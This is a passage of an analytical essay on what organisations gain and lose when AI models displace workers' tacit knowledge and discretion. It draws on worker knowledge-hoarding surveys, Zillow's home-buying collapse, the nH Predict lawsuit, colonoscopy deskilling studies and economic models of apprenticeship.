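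The notes hold "tacit-knowledge residues", meaning traces of experience that surface as people work. The proposal covers only what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and Sundaresan places bodily skill and knowledge that belongs to a whole group "inherently beyond its reach". Bob's reasoning was never tacit in Polanyi's sense, since he had put it into words. Alice lacked it because she didn't know he had it. Sundaresan argues that most such knowledge goes unshared because people are busy or don't know who could use it, and only some because they hide it.

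### Why workers may hold back

Late in 2025, several news outlets reported that workers were hiding what they knew from colleagues for fear of AI (for example, Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces report finds*, 2025). The reports drew on a survey of 4,000 knowledge workers by the Adaptavist Group, a technology consultancy. According to Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace*, more than a third said they were hoarding expertise because they feared AI would replace them, and just under 40% were reluctant to train colleagues in their own strengths.

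A survey like this can't establish that AI is the cause. Researchers had found knowledge hiding to be widespread by 2012, long before companies could train chatbots on employees' emails. Adaptavist also has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps companies with the software their staff use to share information.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports an experiment that gives better evidence. Each of 1,039 American workers watched one of two videos about what AI can do at work. Only one video explained that companies can train such systems on records of their employees. Among workers who had work-related information in personal messages or their AI chat history, those who saw the one with this explanation were about 6% less willing to share any of that information with their employer.

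The effect was larger when the decision involved money. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a later version of the paper, with 971 participants. They could earn a $10 bonus by letting an AI developer use their survey answers, and many took surveys regularly for extra income. Of those who had learned how AI systems use such records, 41% turned the bonus down, compared with 25% of the others. Taking surveys is very different from the work of a nurse or buyer, who may have more to lose by sharing their expertise but also more loyalty to colleagues.

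Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why withholding knowledge may be rational. A simplified version has one worker and two years. Her full knowledge produces output worth 100 a year. Each year she and the firm split equally whatever she adds to what the firm could produce without her. The firm can train an AI on what she reveals in the first year, and the AI can reproduce 60% of it in the second. She can hide up to 40% of her knowledge. They agree on her wage before she decides how much to reveal, and since the firm can't tell what she knows, the wage can't depend on it.

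| Situation | Worker's pay over two years | Firm's share | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 + 50 = 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI, and she doesn't know about the training | 50 + 20 = 70 | 130 | 200 |
| AI, and she withholds 40% in the first year | 30 + 32 = 62 | 98 | 160 |

If she reveals everything, the AI can produce 60 without her, so she adds only 40 in the second year and earns 20. If she withholds, she earns 32 instead. But the firm expects her to withhold and pays her less in the first year, so she ends up worse off than if she could have promised not to withhold. The firm also does slightly worse than it would without AI. Both would gain if the firm could credibly commit not to train the AI on her work.

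In the experiment, 70% of the workers who were asked favoured a right to sell their own work data. Under the model, that right could disappoint them. Suppose two workers know the same things, and the firm can train an equally good AI on either one's records. Once one sells, the other's records are worth nothing to the firm, so neither can hold out for a good price. If they bargain together, the firm gets both sets of records or neither, so the workers can share the gains. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, which a real union would have to settle. The Hamilton Project proposes laws that support workers' ownership of their capabilities, to discourage what it calls "expertise theft".

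Withholding affects the quality of the system as well as pay. If the people with the rarest knowledge have the most to lose, a firm that relies on volunteers will capture mainly knowledge that is easy to replace. Their fear of sharing has some basis. Hoque notes that Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026 and gave AI as the reason, a month after news broke that it was tracking employees' clicks. The timing doesn't show that the click data replaced any of them, but it is unlikely to encourage others to share what they know.

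*Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) points out that a worker who trains an AI on her own skills might benefit by using it to do more and better work, but leaves open whether the net effect is to make her more or less willing to train it. In July 2026, a large consulting firm began a year-long trial of one incentive, which Cullen describes in *Creating AI Coworkers*. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a random half receive recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so.

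### Can tacit knowledge enter a model?

Models that learn from examples, such as CheXpert and the call-centre assistant, don't need anyone to state the rules. The argument some people make, that tacit knowledge can never enter a machine because nobody can program what nobody can state, therefore doesn't apply to them. It was reasonable for expert systems, since every rule in them had to come from someone's words.

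Models can even learn patterns that no expert knew. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model on photographs of the retina, and it distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye doctors didn't know this was possible. The model can't have learned it from their tacit knowledge, because the labels came from patients' records.

One reply is that a model copies an expert's answers without acquiring her knowledge, and may reach them in a different way. This objection is serious when conditions change. In another 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues found that models trained to detect pneumonia could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not seen. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital helped the models predict it in training but not elsewhere. Experts use shortcuts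 too, and the remedy for both is to test them on cases from other places.

Collins's objection concerns knowledge that belongs to a society. Language models have picked up enough of it to follow a loosely worded skill, but they are less reliable with the customs of one office if those customs are unwritten and change every few months.

A model can learn a skill from examples only if its inputs include the cues the expert responds to, the data include her response or the eventual outcome, and there are enough cases. The doctor who pressed on a patient's abdomen felt something she couldn't describe. No model could learn from it if the only records were a scan and a blood test. If the data also included readings from a pressure sensor in her glove and the results of a few thousand operations, a model might be able to. The obstacle here is missing data, and it would be the same if she could describe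 the finding perfectly but never wrote it down.

Yuan similarly suggests that the weak signals experts sense could become partly computable through long-term recording and feedback. No experiment has yet tested that proposal.

### When the system gets more records and sensors

Systems are receiving more of this data. A 2024 OECD survey cited by Cullen and colleagues found that about 90% of American firms monitored their workers in some way, and 55% monitored the content of workers' communications. Systems now often record facts that only Hayek's "man on the spot" used to know.

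The operator's remaining advantage depends on how good the record is. Suppose the AI in the X-ray example now receives a note of whether the patient has a cough, and the note is sometimes wrong for reasons unrelated to the disease, while the operator always knows the correct answer.

| How often the note is right | Expected loss if the AI's estimate decides | Value of the operator's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
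| No note | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0 |

A careless note hardly reduces the value of her knowledge, while an accurate one replaces it.

Operators also have less to explain to a language model once a fact is on record. Meehl's formula for predicting a professor's cinema visits had no term for anything as rare as a broken leg. A language model's training text includes enough about broken legs for it to infer that one makes a visit unlikely. The professor's doctor would only have to report the injury, and perhaps not even that if the model had access to the hospital's records.

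More data can also make an operator's knowledge more valuable. For the frail patient, whose threshold for investigating was 50%, knowing about the cough was worth nothing because the chance of cancer was at most 43% with or without it. Suppose a new blood test divides such patients into two equal groups, with chances of 10% and 30%, and that its result is unrelated to the cough among patients with the same disease. The test alone changes no decision because both chances are below 50%. But in the second group, the absence of a cough now raises the chance to 56%, so the doctor should investigate. If each type of error counts as a loss of 3, her knowledge of the cough is now worth 0.06 per patient.

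A hospital that had stopped asking about coughs because the answer never changed a decision would miss this gain. An organisation that adds a new data source to its system therefore needs to remeasure what its operators contribute, including facts it had previously found worthless.

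## What organisations lose when they discount operators' knowledge

An organisation that stops using what its operators know can lose in three ways. Its decisions may get worse straight away. Errors in its model may go unnoticed because nobody is in a position to object to them. Over the years, its operators may lose skills they no longer practise, and beginners may never acquire them.

Field experiments have measured how discounting operators' knowledge affects immediate decisions, which sometimes got worse and sometimes improved. Claims about unnoticed errors are mostly based on inference. The exception is Allegheny County, where call workers partly corrected a faulty risk score. A few studies have measured changes in skill, but estimates of what lost skill would cost an economy come from mathematical models.

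### Zillow's home-buying business

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses to renovate and resell. An algorithm estimated each house's value. Parker and Putzier (2021), in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, reported that more than 100 pricing analysts checked these estimates against recent sales of similar homes, which reduced the risk of overpaying.

In 2021 Zillow tried to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor. Unnamed employees told reporters that it raised its offers and, to buy faster, limited the analysts' power to question the algorithm's prices. According to Inman (2021), Zillow bought 15,000 homes in the first nine months of 2021, compared with 4,162 in all of 2020. An employee in California said executives had wanted 50% to 60% of owners to accept their offers, but 74% did.

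*Price Prediction Turns Perilous* reports that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, at an average loss of $80,000. On 2 November the company announced that it would close the business and lay off a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for that quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next, according to Wolf Street (2021).

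Mind Matters (2021) blames private information, arguing that the algorithms missed much of what homeowners and estate agents know. Missing this information can be expensive even if the algorithm's valuations are right on average. Suppose that houses with the same recorded data are equally likely to be worth $280,000, $300,000 or $320,000, and owners sell only if the offer is at least what the house is worth. A company that offers $300,000 for every house buys only those worth $280,000 or $300,000, and overpays by $10,000 on average. If an analyst recognises half of the $280,000 houses and offers $280,000 for those, the company's loss is halved.

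| Standard offer | Average overpayment without an analyst | With an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (two-thirds of owners accept) | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $320,000 (all owners accept) | $20,000 | $13,000 |

If this company raises its standard offer and stops using analysts, its average overpayment rises from $5,000 to $20,000. Someone with only those two figures couldn't tell how much of the increase came from each change.

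Zillow's real losses present the same difficulty. The Real Deal (2021) reported that the company's finance chief told investors "we needed to increase our acquisition pace", so Zillow may have accepted some of the overpayment in order to grow faster. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The algorithm had to predict prices three to six months ahead, during a pandemic that had made them unusually erratic. Analysts who compared a house with recent sales might have forecast no better.

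*Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 homes that also points to poor forecasting as the cause of Zillow's losses. Hidden defects in houses should have caused losses everywhere, whereas a bad forecast for a local market would affect some cities more than others. But local analysts might have noticed a market cooling before the algorithm did.

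The financial losses are therefore on record, but the share due to limiting the analysts is unknown. To estimate it, Zillow would have had to compare houses whose prices analysts could change freely with similar houses whose prices they could not. Much of the knowledge was also explicit rather than tacit, since an owner can say that the basement floods and an analyst can list comparable sales.

Some companies in the same business kept people involved where the model was weakest. The Real Deal reports that Orchard did about 70% of its pricing without human involvement, but brought people in when there were too few comparable properties.

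### The dispute over nH Predict

The American insurer UnitedHealth owns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care patients will need after they leave hospital, for example in a nursing home. A patient's doctor may know of something that makes a longer stay necessary, such as a slow-healing wound or steep stairs at home. A legal dispute concerns whether the insurer gave the tool's estimate priority over such knowledge.

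The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to end coverage against doctors' advice. The health news outlet STAT had reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If staff had to meet that goal for each patient, they could hardly act on what they knew. If the goal applied to the average stay, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening someone else's.

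UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool helps staff tell families and carers what a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures can't establish how often the denials were wrong, because the other 99,800 patients may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

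Official findings are narrower than the allegations. In October 2024, the Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth had refused 22.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. These figures don't establish that nH Predict caused the refusals or that the refusals were wrong. The federal agency that runs Medicare had told insurers in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. That guidance doesn't show that UnitedHealth broke the rules.

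The court has not yet decided whether the central allegations are true. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 it ordered the company to disclose records on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*.

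In early December 2026, the parties were still gathering evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The families also argue, in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), that members paid premiums for a claims review they did not receive. By that argument, replacing the review could be a loss to members even if the tool's estimates were good.

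### Errors that leave no trace

Using a tool like nH Predict could produce records that hide its mistakes. Suppose it projects a stay of 14 days for a patient who needs 20, and the insurer stops paying on day 14. If the patient then goes home, the database records a stay of 14 days and the projection looks exactly right. If developers train the next version on records like this, it will learn to repeat the mistake. There is no public evidence that this happened with nH Predict, but it could happen wherever a prediction determines the outcome that people use to check it.

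When operators can object to a projection, their objections form a second record alongside the projections. If doctors often ask for longer stays for patients with slow-healing wounds, the insurer has a reason to check what happens to those patients after they go home. If staff must follow the projection, or have learned that nobody reads their objections, the insurer loses this warning and would need another measure, such as how many patients return to hospital.

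Zillow could check its prices by selling the houses, but this took months. At its third-quarter pace, it would have bought nearly 10,000 more houses in the three months before the first sales exposed a pricing error. If analysts had noticed the error, they could have reported it on the first day, but someone would have had to listen.

An organisation that ignores its operators' knowledge also loses the ability to measure it, because the methods of Alur and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues detect only knowledge that affects decisions. When everyone follows the model, operators will appear to add nothing, even if they know something useful.

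### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Spotting them takes a trained eye, so this case is closer to tacit knowledge than the disputes over house prices and nursing-home stays. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen.

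After late 2021, the centres switched the system on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

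Marcin Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result had surprised him, and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years. If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive when working without it, rather than less able.

The study also can't rule out other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex did not capture. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

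The results with AI are another reason for caution. With the system, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it arrived. Randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection, so the fall suggests that something else had changed, though a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the AI's help could also explain it. The fall was largest at the centre that had started with the highest rate, as one would expect if that rate had been partly luck.

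*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI, but called the finding an early signal because the study was a before-and-after comparison in one country. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only changes along each row of the table are comparable.

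| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For Poland, the last two columns cover the same period. In Norway, the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they learned nothing measurable from it. After it was removed, their rate was no higher than before, adjusting for differences between patients. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial's estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish study's main estimate.

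### Learning by doing the junior work

An organisation could keep all its current experts and still run short of expertise later, because people acquire tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it. Junior staff often do routine work in exchange for this training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has less reason to employ the associate, who then never learns to be a partner.

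Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds this into a model of economic growth. In the version of June 2026, it works as follows:

1. People spend one stage of their career as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's skill.
2. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against a skill that no lender can verify or repossess. They can pay for training only by accepting low wages, and wages can't fall below zero.
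3. Each expert needs several novices. The best experts therefore pass their skill on to more than one person, the least skilled stop practising, and average skill rises with each generation.
4. A new machine takes over some of the novices' tasks. Output rises at once, but each expert now hires fewer novices.
5. The novices who lose their places with the best experts go to weaker ones and learn less. They will be worse teachers in their turn.

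In this model, the best experts automate too much because novices can't pay them the full value of what the novices would have learned. Nobody becomes unemployed, so the number of junior jobs can stay the same while growth slows.

Output grows by a factor of M^θ per career stage, where M is the number of novices each expert needs and θ measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. In Ide's illustration, M falls from 1.7 to 1.2, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over.

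| Career stages after automation | Output compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

These figures show the mechanism and are not a forecast. The 2025 version of the paper, which also lets novices have ideas of their own, gives rough estimates for the United States. The annual growth rate of output per person falls by this many percentage points:

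100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is normal growth (2%), a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65%), and T is the length of a career stage (20 years).

| Entry-level tasks automated | One-off gain in output | Loss of annual growth | Output in 2100 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71% | 0.05 points | 2.7% lower |
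| 30% | 7% | 0.35 points | 14.2% lower |

The results depend heavily on how much of growth is attributed to tacit knowledge. If the share is 30% instead of 65%, the larger loss falls from 0.35 points to 0.07. The calculation also assumes that firms use AI only to replace junior work, and it leaves out any help AI gives to innovation. Ide says the calculation is neither a formal calibration nor a forecast.

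The effect can also reverse if machines free enough of an expert's time to run more projects, since she may then take on more novices than before. An AI assistant can also pass on experts' habits, as the one in the customer-support study did. Ide finds that such assistants could offset part of the loss but might also weaken novices' incentive to learn.

### When training is still worth a master's time

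Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* examines the bargain between one master and one apprentice. AI makes the apprentice's simplest work worthless, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive. The paper compares the two effects using the "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

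A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. A graduate produces 100 a year and keeps it all. An apprentice receives no pay and can leave at any time with whatever she has learned so far. The master must therefore release his knowledge slowly enough that she always prefers to stay. If r is the interest rate and training lasts T years, the most she can produce after t years without wanting to leave is

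y(t) = 100 × e^(−r(T − t))

The apprentice's output grows at the rate of interest, and the master keeps it until she graduates. If training lasts T years and the interest rate is r, his gain in today's money is T × 100 × e^(−rT), which is greatest when T = 1/r. At an interest rate of 10%, training lasts ten years. The apprentice starts at 100/e, or about 37, so the master gives her that much knowledge at the outset.

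AI does not change this arrangement as long as an apprentice who produces 37 still produces more than AI. If AI can produce more than 37, the master has to teach the apprentice more at the start and has less left to sell.

| Output needed to beat AI | Graduate's output | Ratio | Years of training | Master's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 100 | 2.72 or more | 10 | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 347 |
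| 67 | 100 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 270 |
| 83 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 152 |
| 67 | 150 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 541 |

If taking on an apprentice costs the master 200, he stops training anyone in the fourth case. In the last case, AI has also made graduates more productive, so training is more profitable than ever even though the ratio is below e. A ratio above e is therefore enough to keep apprenticeships going, but not necessary.

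The model assumes that apprentices can't pay in any other way. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions alternatives, including public grants and agreements to work for lower pay after training. Luis Rayo would prefer universities to teach students enough to outperform AI from their first day at work, which would move the cost from firms to universities and students.

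Even a firm that trains its own staff may neglect the rest of its industry. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn from the tasks that firms leave to them, and no single firm considers how its automation affects the general supply of skilled managers. Where there is much to learn on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI helps skilled managers create new work for beginners to learn from. In the other, it removes the beginners' work and learning dwindles. The researchers recommend taxing profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks, because a general tax on AI would discourage both automation and task creation.

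### Evidence on junior staff and managers

A 2025 study that Ide cites found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. Another study found a 16% relative decline in the employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but a 2026 study found little effect on earnings in Denmark. Ide points out that these studies don't show where the affected juniors went, so they can't confirm that people are learning from weaker mentors.

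Afrouzi and colleagues cite a more direct test of learning, a 2026 experiment in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. They let a random half use AI. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment measured what people retained from a single session, and a quiz mostly tests knowledge people can put into words.

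The evidence on managers is weaker. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues warn of "epistemic deskilling", in which managers under time pressure ask a chatbot about a problem instead of talking to the people involved. Their argument, described in Human Resources Director's *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* (2026), is theoretical, with no measured effect. Lindebaum's claim that AI can capture only codified knowledge is too strong, as CheXpert shows. But the concern about managers doesn't depend on that claim, because a manager who never talks to her staff will not learn what they know, however good the chatbot's answer.

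### Learning from fewer ways of working

An organisation also learns by comparing different ways of doing the same job. Natarajan Balasubramanian, Yang Ye and Mingtao Xu argued in 2022 that replacing human judgement with machine learning can reduce the variety of routines available to compare. People in different branches develop different routines and form ideas about why they work. Using a model tends to impose a single routine, and its results can show that a practice predicts success without anyone knowing why. The organisation may then become good at repeating what worked in the past but slow to notice that conditions have changed.

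Suppose a chain has 50 shops, and the buyer in one of them starts stocking umbrellas by the door after noticing that customers come in to shelter from the rain. If sales rise, the other 49 can copy her. But if one model had set the layout for every shop using past sales, no shop would have tried umbrellas by the door, so the data would contain nothing to suggest it.

The argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured how much learning firms lose in this way. Firms can also create variety on purpose by having the model try different layouts in randomly chosen shops. This would show more clearly than the buyer's experiment whether a layout works, because her shop may differ from the others. But someone still has to come up with ideas to test, such as the one about umbrellas.

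### The case for removing discretion

Differences among operators are often just inconsistency. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters set prices for the same cases. Two underwriters typically differed by 55%, though executives had expected about 10%. Before using AI, the six experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 12% to 37% of their patients. Their patients differed too, but a range this large suggests that some doctors missed more polyps than others.

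A rule or model treats identical records identically, which removes this inconsistency and any favouritism that depends on who handles the case. It can still be biased, as Allegheny County's tool would have been if the county had followed it automatically. But bias is easier to detect and correct in one model than in hundreds of people. Overrides also made decisions worse in several of the field studies, including those on car parts and hiring.

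Limiting AI use to protect doctors' skills can also mean finding fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Even if doctors' unaided detection really fell by 6.0 points, a hospital would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in at least 43% of colonoscopies. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in such trials were already doing worse without AI because they had become used to it. If their unaided detection had already fallen by the full 6.0 points, the true gain from AI is only 2.1 points, and the hospital would have to use AI in at least 74% of colonoscopies to find more adenomas overall.

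Well-known failures are a poor guide to how often removing operators' discretion goes wrong. Zillow had to report its losses to investors, and journalists and a lawsuit made the nH Predict dispute public, but a firm that improves its pricing by restricting overrides has no reason to announce it.

A model's failures can also be more conspicuous than people's, even if the model is more accurate. Suppose that 100 analysts each value 100 houses, and each tends to value too high or too low, typically by $20,000. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel out, leaving a typical net error of $2,000 per house, or $20 million in total. A model that is typically wrong by only $5,000, but in the same direction for every house, has a typical total error of $50 million. The model is four times as accurate on each house, but its larger total error is more likely to make the news.

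Field experiments are a fairer test because researchers choose the sites before anyone knows the result. But they generally measure profit or accuracy over months, and a trainee may take ten years to become an expert. An experiment can therefore correctly show that a firm gained by removing operators' discretion, yet end long before the firm finds out whether it can replace those who retire.
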